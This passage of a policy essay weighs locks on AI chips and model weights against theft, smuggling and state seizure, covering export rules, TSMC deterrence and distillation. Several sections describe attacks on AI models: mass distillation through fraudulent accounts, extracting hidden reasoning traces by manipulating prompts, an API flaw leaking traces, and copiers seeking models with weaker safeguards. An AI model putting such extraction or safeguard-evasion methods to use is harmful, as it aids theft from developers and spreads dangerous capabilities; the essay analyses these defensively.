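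Unlike the soldiers in Melitopol, a foreign intelligence service would almost certainly know about the lock. But an agency with its own cryptographers and chip laboratories has more reason than a joyrider to think it can break the lock. Fitting secret locks to some chips might protect the rest, as LoJack protected cars that didn't have it. However, China summoned NVIDIA over the mere suspicion of a hidden control, and chipmakers would struggle to sell anything to foreign customers once such a policy became known.

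Encrypted weights have little scrap value, which makes a model a better candidate for benefit denial than a phone, which thieves can still strip for its screen and battery. A seized cluster is more like the harvesters, because much of its equipment stays useful even if the lock holds.

Phone thieves need a buyer in a place where the block doesn't apply, but a government that wants chips for itself needs no buyer and makes the rules where it will use them. It can ignore a foreign register of stolen chips and keep its chips offline. Car immobilisers avoid this problem because they work without a network or help from foreign police. Encryption and offline licences also work this way, so they should work better than kill switches once the stolen goods have crossed a border.

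The results for executive cars are probably a better guide to state theft than the 40% average, because the thieves were professionals who wanted particular, expensive goods. But a state could attack a lock harder than they did. Car thieves took about ten years to defeat the immobiliser, without the $1 billion budget that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker has. A car thief also has to make a profit, whereas a government that wants a model for its military can spend far more on breaking the lock than the model would sell for.

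Commercial chip smugglers are more like professional car thieves, since they have costs to cover and customers who expect working goods. A lock that takes a week of skilled labour to remove from each chip could ruin their business, even if a state laboratory could remove it.

A state can also copy London's criminals and target the people who can open the lock. For a model protected by attested decryption, these are the few administrators who can change the key service's release policy, and some may have relatives in the country that wants the weights.

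## Whether locked AI turns thieves into buyers

Someone who wants a model or a chip can often buy or rent something similar, or make do with a weaker product, instead of stealing it. A lock makes theft less attractive, but what the would-be thief does next depends on which of these alternatives are available. A shoplifter who finds an ink tag on every coat can buy one instead, but a Chinese company that wants NVIDIA's best chips can't lawfully import them.

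### The choice between stealing and buying

Suppose that an asset is worth $V$ to somebody who can use it, and that its lawful price is $P$. A stolen one works with probability $p$. Taking and unlocking it costs $C$, which includes the penalties the thief expects. Theft is then the better deal when

$$pV - C > V - P$$

With invented figures, let $V$ be 100, $C$ 20 and $P$ 60. Buying leaves the taker 40 better off. Theft is worth $100p - 20$ on average, so buying is the better choice once $p$ falls below 0.6. Now suppose the law forbids the sale and the best substitute, perhaps a slower chip from another maker, would leave the taker 15 better off. Theft is then the better choice until $p$ falls below 0.35.

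| Chance that the stolen asset works | What theft is worth | Taker who can buy | Taker who can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | Steals | Steals |
| 50% | 30 | Buys | Steals |
| 30% | 10 | Buys | Uses the substitute |

With a lock that fails half the time, the first taker, who can buy, becomes a customer, while the second, who can't, keeps stealing. A lock turns thieves into buyers only if someone will sell to them. Where no one will, the lock has to be much more reliable before it changes what they do, and they then switch to the substitute. A government that restricts exports may want exactly this result.

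If $A$ is what the best lawful alternative is worth after paying for it, the break-even chance is

$$p^* = \frac{A + C}{V}$$

The owner can therefore make theft unattractive by offering buyers better terms as well as by strengthening the lock. If the price in the example drops from 60 to 40, buying is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.8, so a fairly weak lock is enough.

A lock can also make buying less attractive. If customers fear that a foreign government could switch off their chips, and this lowers a chip's value to them by 15, buying leaves them only 25 better off. The break-even chance then falls from 0.6 to 0.45, so the lock has to be stronger. CSIS points to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have had second thoughts about buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. A thief who gets past the lock, meanwhile, has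 a chip without the feature that honest customers dislike.

### What the three takers want

A smuggler has usually bought the chips at full price and wants to resell them. In late November 2026, servers with NVIDIA's B300, one of its most advanced chips, were openly for sale in China for up to $3.4 million. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put this at five to six times the American price. Before counting transport, bribes and the risk of prison, a dealer with that markup could break even if only one in five or six servers worked, and would still make a good profit if a lock ruined half the shipment.

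The lock might hurt the smuggler more through its effect on buyers. A server whose licence runs out works on the day of the sale but stops a few weeks later. Buyers who knew this would probably offer much less or hold back part of the payment, leaving the smuggler with the loss.

More lawful supply doesn't turn smugglers into buyers, but it can take away their customers, though it would have to reach all of them. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a dealer offering the servers to Russians. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said Iranians also buy from him. Even if Washington let Chinese companies buy whatever they liked, dealers like these could still sell to buyers in Russia and Iran.

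An intelligence service that copies a model's weights mainly wants to run the model without anybody watching. It may also want to study the weights to learn how good a rival's technology is or to find ways to trick the model. Encryption prevents both, which is an advantage over hardware locks, because a thief can still study a stolen chip in a laboratory even if it won't start.

Leading American developers generally sell answers from their best models and keep the weights. An intelligence service would find buying answers a poor substitute for having the weights, because the developer could read its questions. Once the service is inside the network, taking the file also adds little expense. If $C$ is 2 instead of 20 and the best substitute is worth 15, theft is worthwhile when the chance of opening the file is above 17%. The service can store the file and keep trying, so this is the chance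 of ever opening it while it is still useful. On these figures, a service that puts the chance at one in ten should leave the file alone, but one with its own codebreakers may be more optimistic.

The third taker is a government that seizes a data centre, and here much of the benefit may have nothing to do with running models. It can study the hardware, use the building and its power supply, or simply stop a rival from using the machines. If the taker gains $S$ from things the lock can't spoil, the break-even chance becomes

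$$p^* = \frac{A + C - S}{V}$$

With $S$ at 30 and the other figures as in the first example, it falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for a government that could have bought the chips, and from 0.35 to 0.05 for one that couldn't. If the attacker's aim is to deprive a rival of the chips, a tamper response that wrecks them even achieves part of that aim.

How much the lock matters also depends on why the data centre is seized. In an invasion launched for other reasons, occupying one more building adds almost no cost, and the army isn't choosing between stealing and buying. The lock then only keeps the model out of the invader's hands. A government that seizes a foreign company's data centre on its own soil in peacetime has more to lose. It might otherwise have taxed the business for years, and it will want newer chips when the seized ones are out of date. The loss of future supplies belongs in $C$ and could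 easily be the largest part of it.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025 the American government agreed to let Chinese companies buy NVIDIA's H200. This changed the legal supply without changing any locks, so it should give some idea of whether smugglers' customers will buy legally when they can.

Hardly any H200 chips reached China. Feith told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that none had arrived by April. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that "very few" chips had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August. By then China was also granting import licences case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under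 case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Shipments were still small in September, when *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described the terms as tightly controlled.

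TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, reports that the black-market price of a B300 server more than doubled in the six months to June, from 4 million yuan. The rise is only weak evidence against the idea that licensed chips can replace smuggled ones. Licensed H200s should have put downward pressure on prices if they were replacing smuggled chips in large numbers, but the H200 is an older chip and almost nobody had received one. Tougher enforcement can also push up prices by making smuggled chips scarcer.

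Feith gave several possible reasons why China had taken no H200s by April. Some people in Beijing may want Chinese developers to rely on Huawei's chips. Others may be holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, or already getting better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad. The first reason gives buyers a political drawback to weigh along with the price. The second is a bigger problem for the seller, because a buyer who expects a better offer next year has a reason to refuse a fair one now.

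There is still no good evidence that a rise in lawful supply has reduced chip smuggling anywhere. For much of 2025, Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad, and Feith describes an apparent gap in the American rules, opened that May, that let their foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell servers. Smuggling still continued on a large scale. It might have been larger without these alternatives, but nobody can tell from the totals.

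Lawful sales can also fail by supplying forbidden users, which is no better than smugglers supplying them. The Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although it had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Leong (2026) reports in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* that procurement records show a university with close ties to military research also acquired H200s.

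### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced NVIDIA chips could rent time on them in other countries and send their work over the network. This was the main lawful alternative to smuggled chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diversion, used billions of dollars' worth of chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

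Renting was also cheap compared with the black market. A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index quoted by Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. NVIDIA's standard B300 server holds eight chips, and three years is 26,280 hours, so renting the equivalent of one server for that long would cost

$$8 \times 7.72 \times 26{,}280 \approx \$1.6\ \text{million}$$

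including the electricity and the building. A smuggled one cost about $2.8 million in early November, going by Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

A company that wanted only computing power should have rented it. Those that bought smuggled servers presumably had other aims too, such as keeping their data in China or owning machines that no foreign supplier could cut off. Some may have been unable to rent enough. NVIDIA had started to restrict Chinese customers' overseas rentals, and Downing reports that NVIDIA's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

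Rental already includes a form of benefit denial, because the customer never holds the chip and the provider can end access by closing the account. The provider can also watch for suspicious customers. No lock inside a smuggled chip gives the supplier that much control today.

The American licensing rule of 16 November restricted the practice in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Operators there that rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence to buy advanced American chips. Stan reports that they have 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply.

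Within days, Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers tried to sell their capacity in the United States and Western Europe. By 24 November the rental price had fallen to $7.19, down 7% from the end of October. Owners also began offering thousands of B300s for sale. Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for such equipment, told CNBC that the new rule had directly caused the surge. In China, the top price of a smuggled B300 server rose to $3.4 million, up about a fifth from two weeks earlier.

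One would expect prices to move apart like this when a government closes a legal route. The chips became cheaper for people who were allowed to use them and more valuable to people who weren't, which is an incentive to smuggle. But the evidence covers only a few weeks, and other things changed at the same time. NVIDIA was tightening its own limits and had reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and new orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

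The rule may still be justified, because its purpose is to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, and a company that rents chips instead of smuggling them still gets that power. As Feith put it, the chip stays outside China but most of the strategic benefit goes there. If some renters turn to smugglers and the rest do without, the rule may reduce China's total computing power while increasing smuggling. A government that wants to close the lawful route therefore needs a lock more than a government that is willing to sell, and the lock has to be more effective. In the first example, closing that route meant the lock had to bring the thief's chances below 35% instead of 60%.

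### Whether conquest pays

Strategists have debated a larger version of this question for more than a century. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquering an advanced country no longer made the conqueror richer, because modern wealth depended on credit and trade that an invasion would disrupt. But in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the American political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupied industrial societies, including western Europe under Nazi rule, and concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit from them. People under occupation still need food and wages, and most of them go on working.

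Liberman's occupiers could threaten the people who kept the factories running. If a data centre is locked and the key is in another country, the person they need to threaten may be out of reach. A data centre could therefore be worth less to an occupier than a coal mine, provided that nobody on the site can open the lock.

Taiwan has been the main subject of the modern argument because the chipmaker TSMC has its most important plants there. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades. They doubted that the United States could still stop an invasion by force, and wanted China's leaders to expect that even a successful invasion would leave them worse off.

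They call this deterrence by punishment, and reserve "denial" for defeating the invasion. It is partly benefit denial too, since China would capture an island without its most valuable industry. But China also depended on TSMC, and domestic factories made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. Destroying the plants would therefore cut off chips China had been buying before the war, which is a punishment in the ordinary sense. An encrypted model doesn't punish a thief this way, because a thief who can't open it loses only the effort of stealing it.

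McKinney and Harris also wanted to make the alternative to invasion more attractive. They proposed that Washington restate that it doesn't support independence for Taiwan and won't try to change the status quo, so that China's leaders wouldn't think waiting meant losing the island for good. They thought that no single punishment, including Taiwan's threat, would be enough on its own. For AI, the equivalent would be to make buying it lawfully more attractive as well as making theft less valuable.

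The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to their proposal, arguing that Taiwan would suffer more than China from the loss of TSMC and that Taiwan's army needs advanced chips for its own missiles. It prefers an embargo on chips to China, which would leave the factories standing. Eric Chan also disagreed with much of the proposal, according to the US Army War College's *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2*.

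China's government raised the most basic objection itself in December 2021, when its Taiwan Affairs Office published an article saying that it certainly wasn't seeking unification for the sake of TSMC. Beijing would say this whether or not it was true, but its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the company. If the island were worth 100 to China's leaders and the factories made up 10 of that, destroying the factories would still leave 90. Losing the factories as a prize probably wouldn't deter them, though the economic damage might. The same doubt applies to a data centre in a country that an enemy wants for other reasons.

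### Machines that stop without their maker

A less destructive way to make the plants useless may be to disable their extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The most advanced chips require these machines, which print the smallest transistors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Bloomberg report, says that ASML and TSMC can disable the machines if China invades, and that ASML told Dutch officials it could do so remotely. The report relies on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had hinted at something similar in 2023, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

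Switching off the machines meets some of the critics' objections. If Taiwan repelled the invasion, ASML could presumably turn its machines on again, whereas nobody could quickly rebuild a demolished factory. Taiwan's government would also find it easier to order a shutdown than a demolition. Even if nobody sent a shutdown command, the machines need such frequent maintenance that they would soon stop without ASML's spare parts. They resemble a chip with an expiring licence in that the maker can disable them just by withholding support.

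Sales of EUV machines to China have been blocked since 2019, so Chinese factories have no lawful way to get one. In June 2026 DutchNews.nl (2026) reported American claims that one had reached China. Nobody has published evidence for this. ASML argues that because it services the machines, moving one unnoticed is nearly impossible, and running one without the company's knowledge is harder still.

If ASML is right, the chance of getting a stolen machine to work is close to zero, and theft would be pointless even without a lawful seller. According to Feith, Chinese chipmakers buy enormous quantities of other equipment, some of it from Japan and the Netherlands. This fits the comparison, which predicts that a would-be thief facing a very good lock will settle for the best thing on sale. But the evidence is weak, because the factories would need most of this equipment anyway.

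An AI chip doesn't need comparable servicing and can run for years without help from NVIDIA. The proposed licences would create an artificial version of the dependence that ASML's customers have for mechanical reasons. Mechanical dependence is harder for a thief to escape, because a thief who can break a licence check would still have to replace worn-out parts.

### What the taker believes

Thieves decide whether to steal based on their own estimate of $p$, so even an excellent lock won't deter them unless they believe it works. A worthless lock might deter theft for a while if thieves think it is strong.

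If a lock needs somebody to trigger it, the thief also has to believe that the owner will do so. McKinney and Harris saw this as the main difficulty with their plan, because once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan's leaders might prefer to keep the country's most valuable industry. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would start the destruction as soon as an invasion was confirmed. They also pointed to Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. The National Interest replies that a threat isn't effective merely because carrying it out would harm the country making it.

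Another answer is to give the decision to someone with less to lose. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby, then the nominee for a senior Pentagon post, had said that destroying TSMC shouldn't be left to the Taiwanese. China might well find an American threat to Taiwanese factories easier to believe than a Taiwanese one. But the threat might alarm Taiwan almost as much as it alarms China, and foreign-held kill switches raise the same problem.

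Encryption and expiring licences depend little on the owner's courage, because they work even if the owner is too frightened or indecisive to act. But the owner could still give way later. A government that has seized thousands of chips could demand licence renewals in return for releasing hostages or calling off an attack, and it may expect the owner to agree.

What takers expect also depends on whether officials tolerate past violations. When the Commerce Department clarified in May 2026 that Chinese companies abroad needed licences for Blackwells, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance let them keep chips they already had, even smuggled ones. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report themselves. Whoever was right about the wording, a smuggler's customer who expects to keep the chips has a lower $C$ and needs less confidence in getting past a lock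 to buy them.

A published attack can quickly change would-be thieves' beliefs about a lock. Suppose they put their chances of unlocking a chip at 10%, and a researcher then demonstrates an attack that raises their estimate to 50%. In the first example, those who can buy the chip will keep buying, because theft isn't worthwhile for them unless their chances exceed 60%. Those who can't buy will start stealing, because their threshold is only 35%. Lawful supply therefore gives the owner some protection if the lock fails. If a government bans the sale and relies on a lock, a much smaller rise in thieves' estimated chances is enough to make theft worthwhile.

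An intelligence service, the most dangerous attacker, could have opened a lock even if no one has published a way to break it. Researchers usually want credit for finding a flaw, but an intelligence service has good reason to keep one secret so that the maker doesn't repair it. Ordinary smugglers would still be deterred, because they wouldn't know that the lock had been opened.

Makers can earn confidence by publishing their designs and inviting outsiders to try to break them, at the risk that somebody succeeds. News of a break would also give thieves a reason to go back to any encrypted model they had kept but couldn't open.

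## What locking does to the spread of AI

Locks that make stolen models and chips useless should slow the spread of AI, because fewer people can then get working ones by theft. But locks may also make developers and governments more willing to let AI spread. A developer that keeps its weights in two guarded buildings for fear of theft may send them to fifty countries once it believes thieves can't read them. A government may approve chip exports it would otherwise refuse.

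The second effect can outweigh the first even if the lock is good. Take a model that runs unlocked at two sites, each with an invented 1% chance of losing it in a year. The chance of a leak is about 2%. If encryption cuts the risk to 0.1% per site, the developer can use 20 sites and still face only 2%. At 100 sites the chance rises to 9.5%, although each site is ten times safer than before. Roughly, the lock makes a leak less likely only while

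$$n_1 p_1 < n_0 p_0$$

where $n_0$ and $p_0$ are the number of sites and the yearly risk at each without the lock, and $n_1$ and $p_1$ are the same figures with it.

How much a lock slows the spread of AI also depends on how much of the spread comes from theft. For models, the known share is tiny. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, though an owner may never notice that somebody has copied a file. Smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years. Going by these figures, a lock on chips would slow the spread more than a lock on weights. The lock on weights might matter more for where developers are willing to send their models.

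### The case for exporting under lock

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants to use locks to export more. It argues in its essay that wide access to powerful AI makes misuse more likely, while tight restrictions stifle innovation and entrench existing differences in power. To avoid both problems, it proposes hardware that can prove how somebody is using a chip without revealing the customer's data or the developer's model.

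The hardware is essentially flexHEG, with its guarantee processor and sealed enclosure, and the essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports. An exporter would sell chips fitted with this hardware, along with models that run only on such chips. The buyer couldn't move a model to ordinary chips, and the hardware could enforce conditions such as a limit on the size of training runs. IFP thinks this would make it feasible to export AI chips broadly while protecting the models' weights.

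The essay compares the AI market to the market for used cars before odometers. Buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled, so they were reluctant to buy, and the market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage. The comparison fits a bank that wants to know which model it is getting. It fits exports less well, because an export lock restricts the buyer on behalf of somebody else instead of giving the buyer information, as an odometer does.

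IFP doubts that companies will develop the hardware in time on their own, and proposes a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into products. The remaining steps could take years, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones. IFP also warns that spreading AI without security risks spreading dangerous capabilities irreversibly, which implies that the wider exports should wait until the locks exist.

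### American plans to export complete systems

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already promotes exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and applications, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. Executive Order 14320 calls for proposals that combine hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. elsiejang1 expects that American cloud companies will end up running data centres in partner countries, where local employees or the host state could threaten the model weights.

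Companies have to include security measures in their proposals, but elsiejang1 found no specific guidance on what the hardware should do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical standards, had last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first GPU with that feature shipped. Two exporters could therefore both claim to meet the requirement even if one encrypted the weights while they were in use and the other only posted guards at the door.

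The licensing rule of November 2026 moved in the opposite direction. Officials might grant such licences more freely if they trusted a lock, as IFP hopes, but O'Gara and colleagues doubted that locks would loosen existing controls much.

### If the locks failed after export

If a lock fails in a developer's own building, the guards, network and staff can still help stop a thief. In a less trusted country, there may be little other protection, because the owner was relying on the lock when it agreed to the location.

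With models, the damage could be complete within hours. If thirty countries used the same kind of processor, one method of reading its protected memory would expose the model in all of them. A host government would be well placed to use the cheap physical attacks on TEEs, since it could give its engineers as much time with a machine as they needed.

With chips, the loss builds up over time. Using the same invented speed as in the licensing example, $10^{15}$ operations a second, an exported cluster of 100,000 chips with two years of useful life left could do up to

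$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 63{,}072{,}000 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{27}$$

operations. If the licence lock held and a full 30-day allowance remained, a government that seized the cluster would get at most $2.6 \times 10^{26}$, about a twenty-fourth as much. The exporter could still refuse to sell replacements, which would hurt more each year as the chips aged.

The exporter might not know that the lock had been broken, because a foreign intelligence service that had broken it would want more shipments to arrive and so would have reason to keep quiet. Exports could then keep growing for years because the exporter still trusted the lock.

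The harm from a failed lock depends on what would have happened without the exports. A country that couldn't get American chips might have bought worse ones elsewhere, rented computing power, or done without. If it would have built a similar cluster anyway, the failed lock has added little to its power. A developer can also limit its losses by sending abroad only models no better than those anybody can download, so a thief who unlocked one would gain very little.

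### Copying the answers

Even a perfectly locked model can be distilled, because it still has to answer questions and distillation needs only the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

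In June, Anthropic made its next accusation, against people linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網, counts more than 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was reporting far more. The table uses the totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the last column divides each total by the number of days, counting May to July as 92.

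| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

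The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the Alibaba total overlaps with the one from June. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much another model learned from them.

The American government supports the accusation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory that names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation.

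That data would be cheap compared with developing a leading model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and each million tokens cost $25, the bill would be

$$151{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 25 \approx \$7.6\ \text{million}$$

The length and price are invented, but even ten times that sum would be small compared with the billions that Gekker and colleagues mention for research and development. The company would still have to pay for its own training, and its copy would probably be weaker than the original model, which a thief with the decrypted weights would have.

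Anthropic reports that its safeguards against misuse don't transfer to a distilled model. In its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If a lock on the weights pushes a state from theft to distillation, the resulting copy will be worse and slower to produce than a stolen one, but no safer.

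### Making copied answers less useful

Developers have begun to apply benefit denial to distillation too. A modern language model writes out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a hard problem. The trace is valuable for training because another model can learn from it how to reach the answer. Anthropic now gives users a summary instead of the full trace, so that a copied transcript is less useful for training.

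OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that had been trying to extract them since early July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

In October the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's programming interface that had let Xint's researchers get the raw reasoning traces (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Anyone who could send requests to the models could have used it. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the flaw could have made distilling a rival model cheaper.

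OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's defences. O'Shei (2026) reports two of its results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. On an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In a separate experiment on coding and defensive security, models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

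The experiment is good evidence that hiding the trace reduces what a copier gains. The fall in the success rate to 0.2% is impressive, but copiers can try many times. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different approach, and then based a larger campaign on the few that worked. At that rate, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. This estimate applies the success rate from one company's test to an attacker described by another company, so it only indicates the rough scale.

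The three agencies also advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful to the copier. This is close to an ink tag, but a company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be selling that customer faulty answers without saying so. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning on similar grounds. He writes that users pay for the reasoning tokens and often get their first warning from them that an automated process is going wrong.

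Better protection of one model can also send copiers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Dutch car thieves similarly switched to older cars when new ones got immobilisers, but Zhipu wasn't limited to older models because it could still learn from a rival's best one.

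Lawful sales haven't replaced distillation either. 台灣產經新聞網, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they were supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American law allowed this, although a few of the most advanced models were off limits. Alibaba could lawfully buy answers from two leading American developers during the months when Anthropic accuses it of taking them from a third, but it couldn't buy permission to train a competing model on those answers.

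### Models anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on whatever chips they have, so nobody needs to steal them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how good a substitute these models are. For each one, he found the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a common index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

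Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts the lag at about 4.4 months and cites an average of 4 months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla bases its figure on the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take people. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks

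$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. For tasks under eight hours, Mozilla finds that either kind will do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other practical tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

The shorter the lag between a locked model and an equally good one that anyone can download, the less time the lock has to last. If a thief needs four months to decrypt a stolen model and an equally good one is free to download after three, the thief has gained nothing. So a lock may deny a thief most of the benefit even if it can't keep the model secret for ten years. But even a perfect lock can't keep an ability out of the wrong hands for long once somebody publishes a model that has it.

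Raschka's 93-day lag applies only to models on public sale. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a state would probably want to steal. The lag has varied, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release to 175 for Ergo. The three agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is right, some of a locked model's abilities passed through its answers into a model that anyone can download, and the lag could lengthen if developers learned to prevent this kind of distillation.

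Locks on weights can't stop AI from spreading through open releases, because the owners publish those models deliberately. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but it wouldn't have applied to the Chinese company Moonshot.

### China's own chips

Computing power is harder to replace than a model because chips can't be downloaded. A Chinese company that can't get a working American chip can buy one from a domestic maker such as Huawei, but few are available. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that American rules would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in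 2026.

The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Tang and Tran think it generally has better software, faster connections in large clusters and more performance per watt than Huawei's chips, though the gap narrows when engineers carefully tune a Chinese system.

One argument for selling H200s to China was that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran found no sign that the sales policy was changing China's push to make its own chips. Beijing was reportedly approving some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum of Chinese chips, under a so-called "70:30" ratio, and had warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran expected the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese factories expanded.

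The evidence is thin because it dates from February 2026, only weeks after the new rule, and hardly any H200s reached China before August. Sales that small could not slow China's move to domestic supply, so they don't show whether larger sales would. A better reason to expect a small effect in the short run is that chips are scarce in China. As long as Chinese factories can sell every good chip they make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Large imports could hurt domestic makers later, once those makers had chips to spare, but Beijing's purchase rules would protect them.

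A lock on smuggled chips could remove computing power that China can't replace this year, when its domestic output is small, but the lock would matter less with each new Chinese chip factory. Losing the smuggled supply would give Beijing another reason to build those factories sooner.

### Whether fear of remote control sends buyers elsewhere

The complaint that the H20 might contain a hidden kill switch suggests that even the suspicion of remote control can put buyers off. Tang and Tran argue more broadly that every added condition, such as a duty to report who is using the chips, raises a buying country's fear of espionage and gives it a reason to rely on its own equipment. They warn that such controls, which are effective because the other country depends on American technology, may shorten the period of that dependence.

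IFP thinks that good locks would increase trust. It wants the design to be open so that independent experts can confirm that it contains no backdoor. But it also wants the chips to accept updates after sale, including possible changes to the rules they enforce. A buyer who found nothing objectionable in the design would still have to worry about how the rules might change and who could change them.

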